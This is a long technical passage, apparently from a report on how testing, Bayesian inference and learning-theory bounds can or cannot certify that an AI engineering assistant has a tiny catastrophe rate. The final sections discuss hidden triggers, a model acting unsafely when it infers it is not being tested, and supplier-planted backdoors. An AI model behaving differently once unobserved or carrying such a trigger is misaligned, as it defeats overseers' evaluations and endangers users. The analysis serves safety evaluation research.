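Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, far too many for this exception to apply. The assistant comes closer because its operators can run many copies at once, but Butler and Finelli also point out that a tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing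 the answer.

Reliability growth models are meant to predict the failure rate of a program's latest version without testing that version for long. Developers test the program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and use it to make the prediction. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% over six successive versions. This was still far above the target, which was 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at ten inputs a second.

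If the fitted trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But each successive fault causes failures less often, so it takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 10¹⁴ test cases, or 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system that receives one input a minute and can be tested a thousand times faster than real use, it would take between 19 and 66 years. All these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a trend observed at failure rates around one in a thousand holds down to 10⁻¹⁵.

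They make a similar argument about running several programs and comparing their answers. Suppose one program fails once in 100,000 hours. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which would be good enough. But if they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent when the true rate was a thousand times too high. An experiment can therefore refute independence when programs are fairly unreliable, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it at the very low failure rates required.

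Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either settle for a level of reliability that experiments can measure or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. Their argument is about what anyone can demonstrate, so some aircraft software may in fact be more reliable than experiments can show.

### How far a clean record reaches

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the catastrophe rate, but operators may prefer to know how likely next year is to pass without a catastrophe. Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible rate was before the test. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini did this calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

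For the assistant it goes as follows. Start with a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each clean test makes high rates less plausible, because a model with rate p would have passed it with probability 1 − p. After n clean tests, averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the probability that the next N requests are also clean:

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

When N equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after a billion clean requests there is an even chance that the next billion will also be clean. For a 99% chance, the number of future requests can be only about a hundredth of the number already completed without failure. A 99% chance of a clean year would require about 99 billion clean tests.

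A more optimistic prior reduces the amount of testing needed. Some priors have the same effect as adding b failure-free tests to the n that were actually run. The chance of a year of N requests without failure is then roughly (b + n) / (b + n + N). If the operators have run a billion tests without failure and want a 99% chance that the next billion requests are also failure-free, b has to be 98 billion. Their prior beliefs then account for 98 billion of the 99 billion tests counted as evidence.

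Littlewood and Strigini allowed for prior beliefs, but examined whether experience with similar products, good engineering practice and models of a system's structure could justify them. They concluded that even a combination of such evidence was not enough to validate the most demanding targets for complex software. The record of older products is convincing only if the new product resembles them in the ways that affect failure, which is hard to show for a learned model with new capabilities.

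### Starting from a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this difficulty. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a plausibility to every failure rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵ and beyond. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), arbitrary details of the prior can decide the conclusion when a test produces few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a partial belief that the assessor can justify. It reports the result from the prior that gives the least confidence among all those consistent with that belief.

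Suppose engineers have grounds to be 90% confident that the assistant's catastrophe rate is at most 10⁻¹², and they want 95% confidence that it is at most the target of 10⁻¹¹. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability at exactly 10⁻¹², the highest rate the belief allows, because failure-free tests support that rate less than any lower one. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻¹¹, because rates that miss the target are hardest to detect by testing when they are close to it.

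A model with a rate of 10⁻¹² passes 83 billion tests without a failure with probability 0.92, and a model with a rate just above 10⁻¹¹ does so with probability 0.436. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives the lower rate a weight of 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and the higher rate a weight of 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. The lower rate has 95% of the total weight, so 83 billion failure-free tests are enough for 95% confidence in it. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

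| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹² | Clean tests for 95% confidence in at most 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 billion |
| 80% | 173 billion |
| 90% | 83 billion |
| 94% | 21 billion |
| 95% | none |

The table shows that an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more tests than the rule of three requires, and that only an assessor who is already nearly convinced needs far fewer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them is already relatively high.

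The belief must also be about rates at or below the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives 80% confidence in a rate below 10⁻³ as an example of what an assessor might be able to say. This belief would be useless for the assistant, because the least favourable prior could place all of that 80% just above the target of 10⁻¹¹. No number of failure-free tests would then produce any confidence that the assistant meets the target.

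A belief that the assistant is probably perfect reduces the number of tests needed much more. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that it will never act catastrophically, and know nothing about its rate if they are wrong. After 3.4 billion clean tests, the chance of a catastrophe in the next billion requests is at most 1%, whatever that rate is. The chance is greatest at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the rate were much higher, the tests would probably have exposed it, and if it were much lower, next year would probably be clean anyway. The operators therefore meet their yearly tolerance with about a hundredth of the tests that the rule of three requires. A rate above 10⁻¹¹ is still possible, but it is improbable enough to meet the tolerance.

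The 90% is hard to justify. For a small, fixed program, engineers might base it on a proof or on years of operation of closely related programs. Nobody has comparable grounds for a learned model with billions of weights. One could start from the previous version's record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the method that do this for self-driving cars, using safe operation before a software change as evidence about the changed system. They also rely on assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. That might be reasonable for a small repair, but retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations nobody checked.

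### The driving record

Self-driving cars are the largest real-world test of learned systems in a setting where failures can kill people. A single crash is harmful but not catastrophic in the sense used for the assistant, which is one reason companies are allowed to run this test on public roads.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimated how many miles such a test would need. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than that. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it were similar to the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

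Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly reached the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts below are derived from the differences Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact.

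| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The result for injuries is strong, and the main uncertainty is in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction for all injuries would be about 74%. The count of serious crashes may also miss a few cases, because it depends on police reports and Waymo classes a case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result.

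In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurance industry body, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, its overall crash rate was 4% higher.

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. The three serious crashes in its count include any fatal ones. If none of them was fatal, the 95% upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it is 2.9. The human rate in the United States has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The two rates are only roughly comparable, since the human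 rate includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Still, the mileage alone cannot yet establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. In January 2026, Zipper took a similarly cautious view of the evidence as a whole in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

Waymo offers other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars obey speed limits and don't drive drunk. When its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it relies on the simulator and on the assumption that future fatal crashes will resemble those of human drivers, since past human crashes would not include a new kind of failure.

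The record also reflects a whole transport service, much of which people can inspect and control. Engineers chose the streets and set the rule about speed limits, and the cars travel only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Brakes, wheels and airbags follow well-understood physics. Human agents can respond to the car's requests for guidance in unusual situations, and the company evaluates each new release before its cars carry passengers. The learned software might do much worse without these supports. Sometimes a support fails rather than the software. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviews 45 serious crashes and identifies one in which a front wheel came off as the most clearly the company's fault.

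Waymo's mileage also combines many software and hardware versions, because dividing it by version would leave too few miles for each. The average across versions shows whether the service has reduced crashes so far. Applying it to next month's software requires assuming that updates don't introduce new dangers. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using a separate safety case, a structured argument that combines tests with analysis of the system, rather than this record.

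### Measuring the rate in use

Heavy traffic doesn't shorten the years of testing a language model needs, because a larger service also needs a lower catastrophe rate per request. A popular model can answer more requests in a day than a fleet of cars drives miles in a year, and at a billion requests a day it reaches 300 billion in 300 days. But if a service handles N requests a year and tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, its target rate is 0.01/N per request. The rule of three then requires 300N requests without a catastrophe, which is 300 years of the service's own traffic for any N.

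Gathering the evidence from real use also exposes the public to the risk. A model with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹¹ has a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe during 300 billion real requests. A model would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, some 300 times lower than the 10⁻¹¹ target, to have a 99% chance of completing those requests without a catastrophe.

The usual compromise is staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few users and expands as the clean record grows. The 2026 paper on operational data describes a version for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which conservative predictions from the record so far determine the next stage. This keeps the risk of each stage small, but the total risk still grows with each stage. Under the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the chance of growing from a billion clean requests to ten billion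 without a catastrophe is 10%, whether the company expands in one step or in two hundred. Stages can lower that risk only if the company stops in response to something short of a catastrophe, such as a near miss. If the company is 90% sure beforehand that the model is perfect, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at least 90%, but that confidence has to come from evidence other than the deployment.

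Developers also replace their models. If the assistant's operators install a new version every three months, each version answers 250 million requests. Answering them all without a catastrophe can at best rule out rates above 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than a thousand times the target. This also assumes that catastrophes show up promptly, but a flaw in a chemical plant's design may cause no harm until years after the assistant suggested it.

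## What training on samples can guarantee

A failure-free test can show that the engineering assistant is safe enough, but a developer whose model fails the test has to start again. A guarantee about training would be more useful because it would establish in advance that a learner (the procedure that turns examples into a model) will very probably produce a model with a catastrophe rate below 10⁻¹¹. Mathematicians have proved many guarantees of this form, but all of them assume that the correct function belongs to a restricted set.

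### Why data alone are not enough

The no-free-lunch theorem explains why some limit is necessary. No learner does well under every possible relationship between inputs and correct answers.

For example, suppose every request calls for either opening or closing a valve, and one action is safe while the other is catastrophic. There are four kinds of request, and the training examples give the safe action for three of them. If every combination of safe actions is possible, two combinations fit the examples, and they differ on the fourth kind. Whichever action the learner takes on a request of that kind is catastrophic under one of the two combinations, and the learner can't tell from the examples which combination is true.

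The same argument works on a larger scale. Suppose there are 2n equally likely kinds of request and the learner sees n examples, so at least half of the kinds remain unseen. Averaged over all possible combinations of correct answers, the learner gets half of the unseen kinds wrong, so its average catastrophe rate is at least 25%. Some combination must be at least as bad as the average, so for every learner there is a combination that gives it an expected catastrophe rate of at least 25%, even though a perfect rule exists for that combination.

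Some real requests are more likely than others, and the dangerous ones may be very rare. The probability that n examples all miss a region of requests with total probability p is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a failure-free test. If p is 10⁻¹¹, there is a 99% chance that none of a billion training examples falls in the region. Even an example that does fall there helps only if its answer carries over to the other requests in the region.

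The valve example leaves out the option of declining. If declining is always safe, a learner can avoid ever causing a catastrophe by declining every unfamiliar request, but such an assistant is of little use to engineers with new projects. A learner that can ask a trusted supervisor can avoid catastrophes in a similar way. The safety of declining and the availability of a trusted supervisor are both structural assumptions.

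### Limiting the class of functions

Suppose the correct rule is one of K candidate functions that the developers fixed before seeing any data, and the learner picks a candidate that agrees with all n examples. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate survives is at most K times as large. To keep it below delta, the learner needs

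n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/delta)) / ε.

The errors include needless refusals as well as catastrophic approvals, so a bound on errors is also a bound on catastrophes.

Many classes contain infinitely many functions, which makes ln K infinite. The VC dimension d then takes its place, and the number of examples needed grows as

(d + ln(1/delta)) / ε.

This is the standard bound when the class contains a perfect function. Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that a suitable learner achieves it. A learner that picks an arbitrary function consistent with the data may need up to about ln(1/ε) times as many examples for the d term, a factor of about 25 at ε = 10⁻¹¹.

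No learner can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the class shatters d requests, one of which is common, and the rest have a combined probability of 4ε. By the valve argument, the learner gets half of the unseen requests wrong on average. To reach an error rate of ε, it has to see about half of the rare requests, which takes roughly d/(6ε) examples.

For a small class, the bound requires only slightly more examples than a test. Suppose a design is catastrophic exactly when its working pressure exceeds an unknown threshold, so that d is 1. A bold learner approves every pressure below the lowest catastrophic one in its examples. It goes wrong only if no example fell just above the threshold, and about 300 billion examples make its catastrophe rate lower than 10⁻¹¹ with 95% confidence. A cautious learner approves only pressures up to the highest safe one in its examples. If the threshold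 assumption is true, its catastrophe rate is zero from the first example, and more data only reduce needless refusals.

Caution works less well if the dangerous pressures form a band, because until the learner sees a catastrophic example, it can approve only the exact pressures it has already seen. If 4 bar is catastrophic and 3 and 5 bar are safe, then everything below 3 and above 5 must be safe too.

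For the billion-weight network described earlier, with a VC dimension of about two trillion, the bound requires about 2 × 10²³ examples at 10⁻¹¹. Computers store weights with limited precision, which reduces this number. With 16 bits per weight, there are 2 to the power of 16 billion possible networks, so ln K is about 11 billion and the number of examples falls to 1.1 × 10²¹. The assistant's users would need 1.1 trillion years to send that many requests.

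Networks learn useful behaviour from far less data than the bound requires, because real tasks are much easier to learn than the worst case. The bound shows only that network size alone cannot justify a guarantee from fewer examples.

In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved that sample requirements are finite for any fixed network built from standard layers, including transformers with a fixed input length, even if the weights can be arbitrarily large. The theorem does not assume that the class contains a perfect function, and the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At ε = 10⁻¹¹, that factor alone is 10²². The theorem does not specify the constants for each architecture, and Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish architectures.

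### Training guarantees and held-out tests

A held-out test, which uses examples that the learner never saw, is the special case K = 1. The developers have already chosen one function, so ln K is zero and only ln(1/delta)/ε remains, which is the rule of three. The test needs 300 billion examples, however many weights the model has.

The same formula gives how many examples are needed to test several models on one set. If developers fix twenty versions in advance and accept any that passes, they need 600 billion examples instead of 300 billion, because ln 20 adds about 3 to the existing 3.

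The disadvantage is that the model may fail the test. If training produces an assistant with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹, its chance of handling 300 billion requests without a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹³⁰. The developers learn that the model is unacceptable, but they have no assurance that the next one will be better. The training bound gives them that assurance if they can supply 10²¹ examples and know that the class contains a perfect function.

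### Bounds for real networks

Between these extremes lies a family of bounds that charge for how much the learner took from the data. The argument for K candidates divides the allowed error probability, delta, equally among them. Developers can instead give larger shares to the functions they consider more plausible, provided they settle the shares before seeing the data. One way is to fix a code that describes each function as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A function with a description of L bits receives a share of 2^(−L), and the requirement becomes

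n ≥ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / ε.

A function with a short description therefore needs few examples, a result called a compression bound. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this to learners that choose a probability distribution over functions. These bounds get looser as that distribution moves further from a prior fixed in advance. Both kinds of bound also have versions for models that make some errors on the training data.

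Until recently, most such bounds for large networks were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error rate of 100%. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) certified an error rate of at most 31.5% for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and about 74% for one that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Random guessing on the photographs would be wrong 90% of the time. Developers can get much tighter bounds by using part of the data to choose the prior, but García-Pérez and colleagues note that on harder tasks this becomes equivalent to an ordinary split between training and test data.

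Language models allow a better approach, because developers can start from a capable model and train only a small adjustment. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied this approach in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* to models that judge whether another model's responses are safe, as a catastrophe detector would for the assistant. They froze the original judge, trained as few as one number per layer, and rounded each number to a few bits. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adjustment took 80 bits.

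Their best certificate covers a judge adapted on 300,567 labelled examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 16.9%, and its measured error on separate data was 16.2%. With only 792 examples, the best certificate capped the error rate at 36%. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave somewhat more accurate judges, with errors of around 14% on the larger dataset. But those adjustments took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and all the certificates for these judges were vacuous.

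The 16.9% is about 17 billion times the assistant's target. Better mathematics could hardly lower it, because the judge does make mistakes on about one case in six. Even if the judge made no mistakes on all 300,567 examples, the certified error rate, with an 80-bit adjustment, would be no lower than about 2 in 10,000. The certificate also combines false alarms and missed dangers, so it does not give the miss rate that the operators would need for a checker.

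Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to a model with 4 billion weights that learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a large adjustment to the model without constraints, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. This works because the bound depends only on the final adjustment, not on how the developers found it. The small version kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy and was almost 15,000 times more compressible.

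Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 percentage points below what they measured. That is impressive for a model of this size, but even a 6-point margin is 6 billion times as large as 10⁻¹¹. In bounds of their form, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it from 6 points to 10⁻¹¹ would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as much data.

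*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds for whole language models. It describes a model by its training instead of its weights. A student model proposes its own training text, a stronger teacher picks which proposals to use, and the code records only the picks. Where student and teacher agree, a pick takes almost no bits to record. The code needs close to one bit per weight for models trained on about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and fewer bits per weight as models grow. This partly answers García-Pérez and colleagues' complaint that PAC-Bayes penalties grow with the number of weights, even when the network uses them to represent something much simpler.

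But Qiu and colleagues bound the average loss per token, which measures how well the model predicts text, and catastrophes barely affect that average. If the loss were 20 units higher on one token in 100 billion, the average would rise by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The table applies the compression bound to the assistant. It assumes no failures on any of the examples and 95% confidence.

| What the data select | Bits to describe the choice | Examples needed for 10⁻¹¹ | Years of the assistant's traffic |
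|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the model is already fixed | 0 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 300 |
| One of 20 fixed models | 4.3 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 600 |
| A minimal adjustment | 80 | 5.8 × 10¹² | 5,800 |
| A large LoRA adjustment | 28 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 billion |
| A billion weights at 1 bit each | 1 billion | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 69 billion |
| A billion weights at 16 bits each | 16 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.1 trillion |

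The top row is the held-out test, which compression cannot improve on. Compression bounds are therefore most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside. On their smallest dataset, Lamb and colleagues got certificates up to 27 percentage points tighter than those from a very small held-out set. Once they held out about a tenth of the data, the held-out test gave tighter certificates.

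### What compressibility assumes

Compressibility does not have to be assumed, because the developers can compress the finished model and count the bits. The guarantee does assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. It also assumes that the developers fixed the compression code before seeing the data, and for an adjusted model that code includes the original model. The 8 billion weights of the frozen judge add nothing to the bound only because they did not depend on the examples. If the original model's makers had already trained it on those examples, the certificate would be invalid.

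Zhu and colleagues also consider what happens when the input distribution changes. If labelled examples from the new distribution are available, the model can be tested on them in the ordinary way, and the guarantee no longer includes a complexity penalty. Without such examples, the guarantee no longer applies.

A model with a short description can also behave unsafely. An instruction such as "if the request contains this serial number, propose the unsafe design" might add a few hundred bits to a model that already takes a billion bits to describe. The compression bound would hardly change, and the model would behave the same with or without the instruction on training examples that lack the serial number. The bound does limit how often such an exception can apply, but at a billion bits and any realistic amount of data, that limit is far above 10⁻¹¹.

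### Claims that safe learning is impossible

Some recent papers go much further than the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that nobody can make a capable learned system safe. Most of their theorems concern whether bad inputs exist, or whether anyone could rule them all out, so they don't determine the catastrophe rate.

A model can learn a safety rule without examples from every context if the class of possible rules is limited enough. With the pressure threshold, for instance, one safe result at 5 bar shows that infinitely many lower pressures are also safe. This is a counterexample to the opening claim of *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) that teaching a safety rule takes examples from every context. The paper presents this requirement as a paradox, because such examples would amount to a list of every rule the task requires, and developers use machine learning because they cannot write that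 list.

Yao then gives several theorems about models that can fit any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs. Yao assumes that safety must cover every possible input and that society's tolerance for error falls towards zero as systems become more capable.

A theorem by Yao states that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so that a random choice of weights would never produce one. A network counts as safe here only if it stays safe under small changes to its input. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin varies continuously with its weights. But if that is true and a network has more margin than it needs, every network with sufficiently similar weights is also safe, so safe networks occupy a positive volume. A network that firmly declines every request has this extra margin. In Yao's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) had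 a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. Even a correct version of the theorem would describe only random weights, whereas training searches for good ones.

Verifying that a model is safe on every m-bit input is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient in all cases. The proof builds a model that is safe exactly when a given logical formula is always true, so a fast safety checker could also quickly test whether any such formula is always true. This result concerns the difficulty of verifying arbitrary models, not how often they fail. Developers need a proof for only one model, and they can choose a model that makes the proof easier.

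The hardness result also covers only error tolerances below 2^(−m). A tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ is below that threshold only if the inputs have at most 36 bits. There are about 69 billion such inputs, so the operators could test them all in fewer runs than the 300 billion of a failure-free test. By the paper's formula, the threshold shrinks as m grows, so a fixed tolerance moves out of the intractable range as systems become more complex. This contradicts Yao's argument that tolerances such as 10⁻⁹ fall in that range for any sufficiently complex system.

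Only one of the theorems puts a lower limit on the risk of a learned model. It assumes that the prior gives safe policies a total probability of zero and that every other policy has at least some minimum risk, so the learned policy must have at least that risk. But the paper gives no reason why an imperfect policy could not have a risk as low as 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰. The zero-probability assumption fails for models with rounded weights, because Lamb and colleagues use a prior that gives every possible model a positive probability.

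A further theorem is that learning about a disaster of probability p takes more than 1/p real-world samples. This restates the (1 − p)^n calculation. It holds for a learner that must wait for disasters to happen, but engineers can also describe or simulate them. Yao gives only informal sketches for two other claims, that safety rules contain more information than a network can store and that training for capability works against safety.

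Later that year, Yao (2025) argued in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that any useful network must be full of catastrophic points. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The paper defines a "catastrophe" as an abrupt change in the output after a small change in the input, whether or not it causes harm. A controller that shuts a valve as soon as the pressure passes 5 bar would count as catastrophic, even though shutting the valve is the safe action.

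The central theorem is that the share of inputs free of such abrupt changes falls exponentially as a network grows. The paper calculates that over 40% of the input space is unstable for a network with 100 units and two inputs. These calculations treat points as unstable if they are near a boundary where the network's slope changes. But the output bends at such a boundary without jumping, so points near it need not be unstable.

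The argument also fails to distinguish what a type of network can represent from what a particular trained network does. A network with a trillion weights can represent very unstable functions, but if all its weights are zero, its output never changes. The paper's claim that almost all smooth functions are densely packed with singularities relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney. But in Whitney's result for maps of the plane, the typical singularities are folds along curves and isolated cusps, so most points in the plane are not singular.

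Yao accepts that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because the inputs people use occupy a small part of the input space. Yao's claim is therefore only that bad inputs exist, and it sets no lower bound on the catastrophe rate under real requests.

Other papers draw on mathematical logic. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem (no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement) to systems that try to block all undesirable prompts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies a similar limit to gatekeepers that decide which AI agents may run. The assistant's operators can accept both limits because they need to certify only one safe program and can reject many others. A fixed-size network that reads inputs of limited length also has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes its calculation,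 so checking every input is possible in principle. It is infeasible in practice because there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes more relevant work from 2024. This work implies that training methods that make bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it cannot guarantee safety against prompts written to elicit it. This result also concerns the existence of bad inputs, and it could hold for a model that fails on fewer than 1 in 100 billion ordinary requests. But it matters once the assistant is open to the public, because some users will look for those inputs.

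## When the model behaves differently after testing

The rule of three and the training bounds assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. A mismatch does little harm if the assistant answers both kinds alike, but if its behaviour depends on the difference, the test can miss any amount of danger. Suppose the operators' staff write the test requests, and a purchase-order number appears in one in a million of them but in one in ten customer requests. If the assistant gives a catastrophic answer whenever a request contains such a number, it will probably pass a test of 100,000 requests and then fail about 270,000 times on its first day.

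The purchase-order number is a hidden trigger, meaning a condition that makes the model behave unsafely and is rare or absent in testing. A hidden trigger can arise without anyone intending it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A more worrying case would be a model that behaves unsafely when it infers that nobody is testing it.

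### Two models with the same test record

Srivastava derives a lower bound on the error of any method that estimates a model's risk from such a test. Let ε be the probability that a test request contains the trigger, δ the probability that a real request does, and L the extra loss that the trigger causes. For the assistant, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, so L = 1 means that the trigger always leads to catastrophe.

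The argument compares two assistants, one that is safe on every request and one that gives the same answers except when a request contains the trigger. A tester runs one of them on m independent test requests, without knowing which, and then estimates its catastrophe rate in deployment.

The two assistants can produce different records only if at least one of the m test requests contains the trigger. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them does, and the tester sees the same answers from either assistant.

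In deployment, the safe assistant's catastrophe rate is zero and the unsafe assistant's is δL. If the tester's estimate is below δL/2, it is too low by more than δL/2 for the unsafe assistant, and if it is δL/2 or higher, it is too high by at least δL/2 for the safe assistant.

Now let a coin toss decide which assistant the tester receives. When the records are identical, the tester can only guess, and the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. The probability of a wrong-side estimate is therefore at least (1 − ε)^m / 2, and each one is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying the two gives an average error of at least

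(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Since this is an average over two assistants, the expected error for at least one of them must be that large. This holds for any statistical method the tester uses.

In the purchase-order example, ε is 10⁻⁶, δ is 0.1, L is 1 and m is 100,000. The test misses the trigger with probability 0.905, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. That is more than two billion times the assistant's target of 10⁻¹¹. The true rate is 0 for one of the two possible assistants and 0.1 for the other, so a tester who reports zero after a clean test is wrong by 0.1 about the second.

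The bound could be twice as large when the records are identical. Any estimate's distances from 0 and from δL add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2 instead of δL/4. In the example, the bound is then 0.045.

A longer test reduces the bound quickly once it is likely to include the trigger:

| Test requests | Chance of missing the trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
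|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.023 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.0092 |
| 3 million | 0.05 | 0.0012 |
| 10 million | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 million | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Thirty million requests are only eleven days of the assistant's traffic, but the operators do not know ε. If ε were 10⁻¹³, even the 300 billion requests of a full failure-free test would miss the trigger 97% of the time, and the assistant could still fail on a tenth of real requests. To guard against every trigger that is up to 100,000 times as common in use as in testing, the operators would have to show a rate below 10⁻¹⁶ in the test, which would take 3 × 10¹⁶ requests without a failure, or 30 million years of traffic.

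### Testers who choose their requests

A tester who suspects purchase-order numbers can simply add them to the test requests. Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each request in the light of the answers so far. To defeat them, the proof scatters the trigger at random among all possible requests, so that any request has probability ε of setting it off, however the tester chose it. A test of m requests then finds the trigger with probability at most mε, and the error is at least

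(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still more than 20,000 times the assistant's target but 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing.

The bound is smaller because it no longer contains δ. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, just as common in customers' requests as in the tester's. Srivastava remarks that a large gap between ε and δ then becomes a computational matter. The theorem that produces such a gap assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. If they do, there are models for which every real request contains the trigger, while an efficient tester without the secret can barely do better than chance at telling safe from unsafe. The result also requires that the tester be unable to compute the function. Nobody has proved that trapdoor one-way functions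 exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The secret arguably matters more than the cryptography, because someone who sees only a model's outputs cannot expect to guess a long enough secret in any feasible number of attempts, even with unlimited computing power. Future events might act as a similar secret in ordinary use, since next year's customers will mention events that today's testers can only invent. Whether that helps a model recognise a test depends on how well it can tell invented events from real ones.

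Both bounds concern worst-case models built for the proofs. Srivastava states that they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. The proofs also assume that the unsafe assistant matches the safe one exactly on every request without the trigger. A trained model might give odd answers to requests that resemble the trigger, which would alert a careful tester. The bounds would also not apply to a probe that could read the trigger from the model's internals.

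### Triggers that someone plants

A hidden trigger could also be deliberate. The operators might buy the assistant from a supplier who has secretly altered it to misbehave on certain requests, a modification known as a backdoor.

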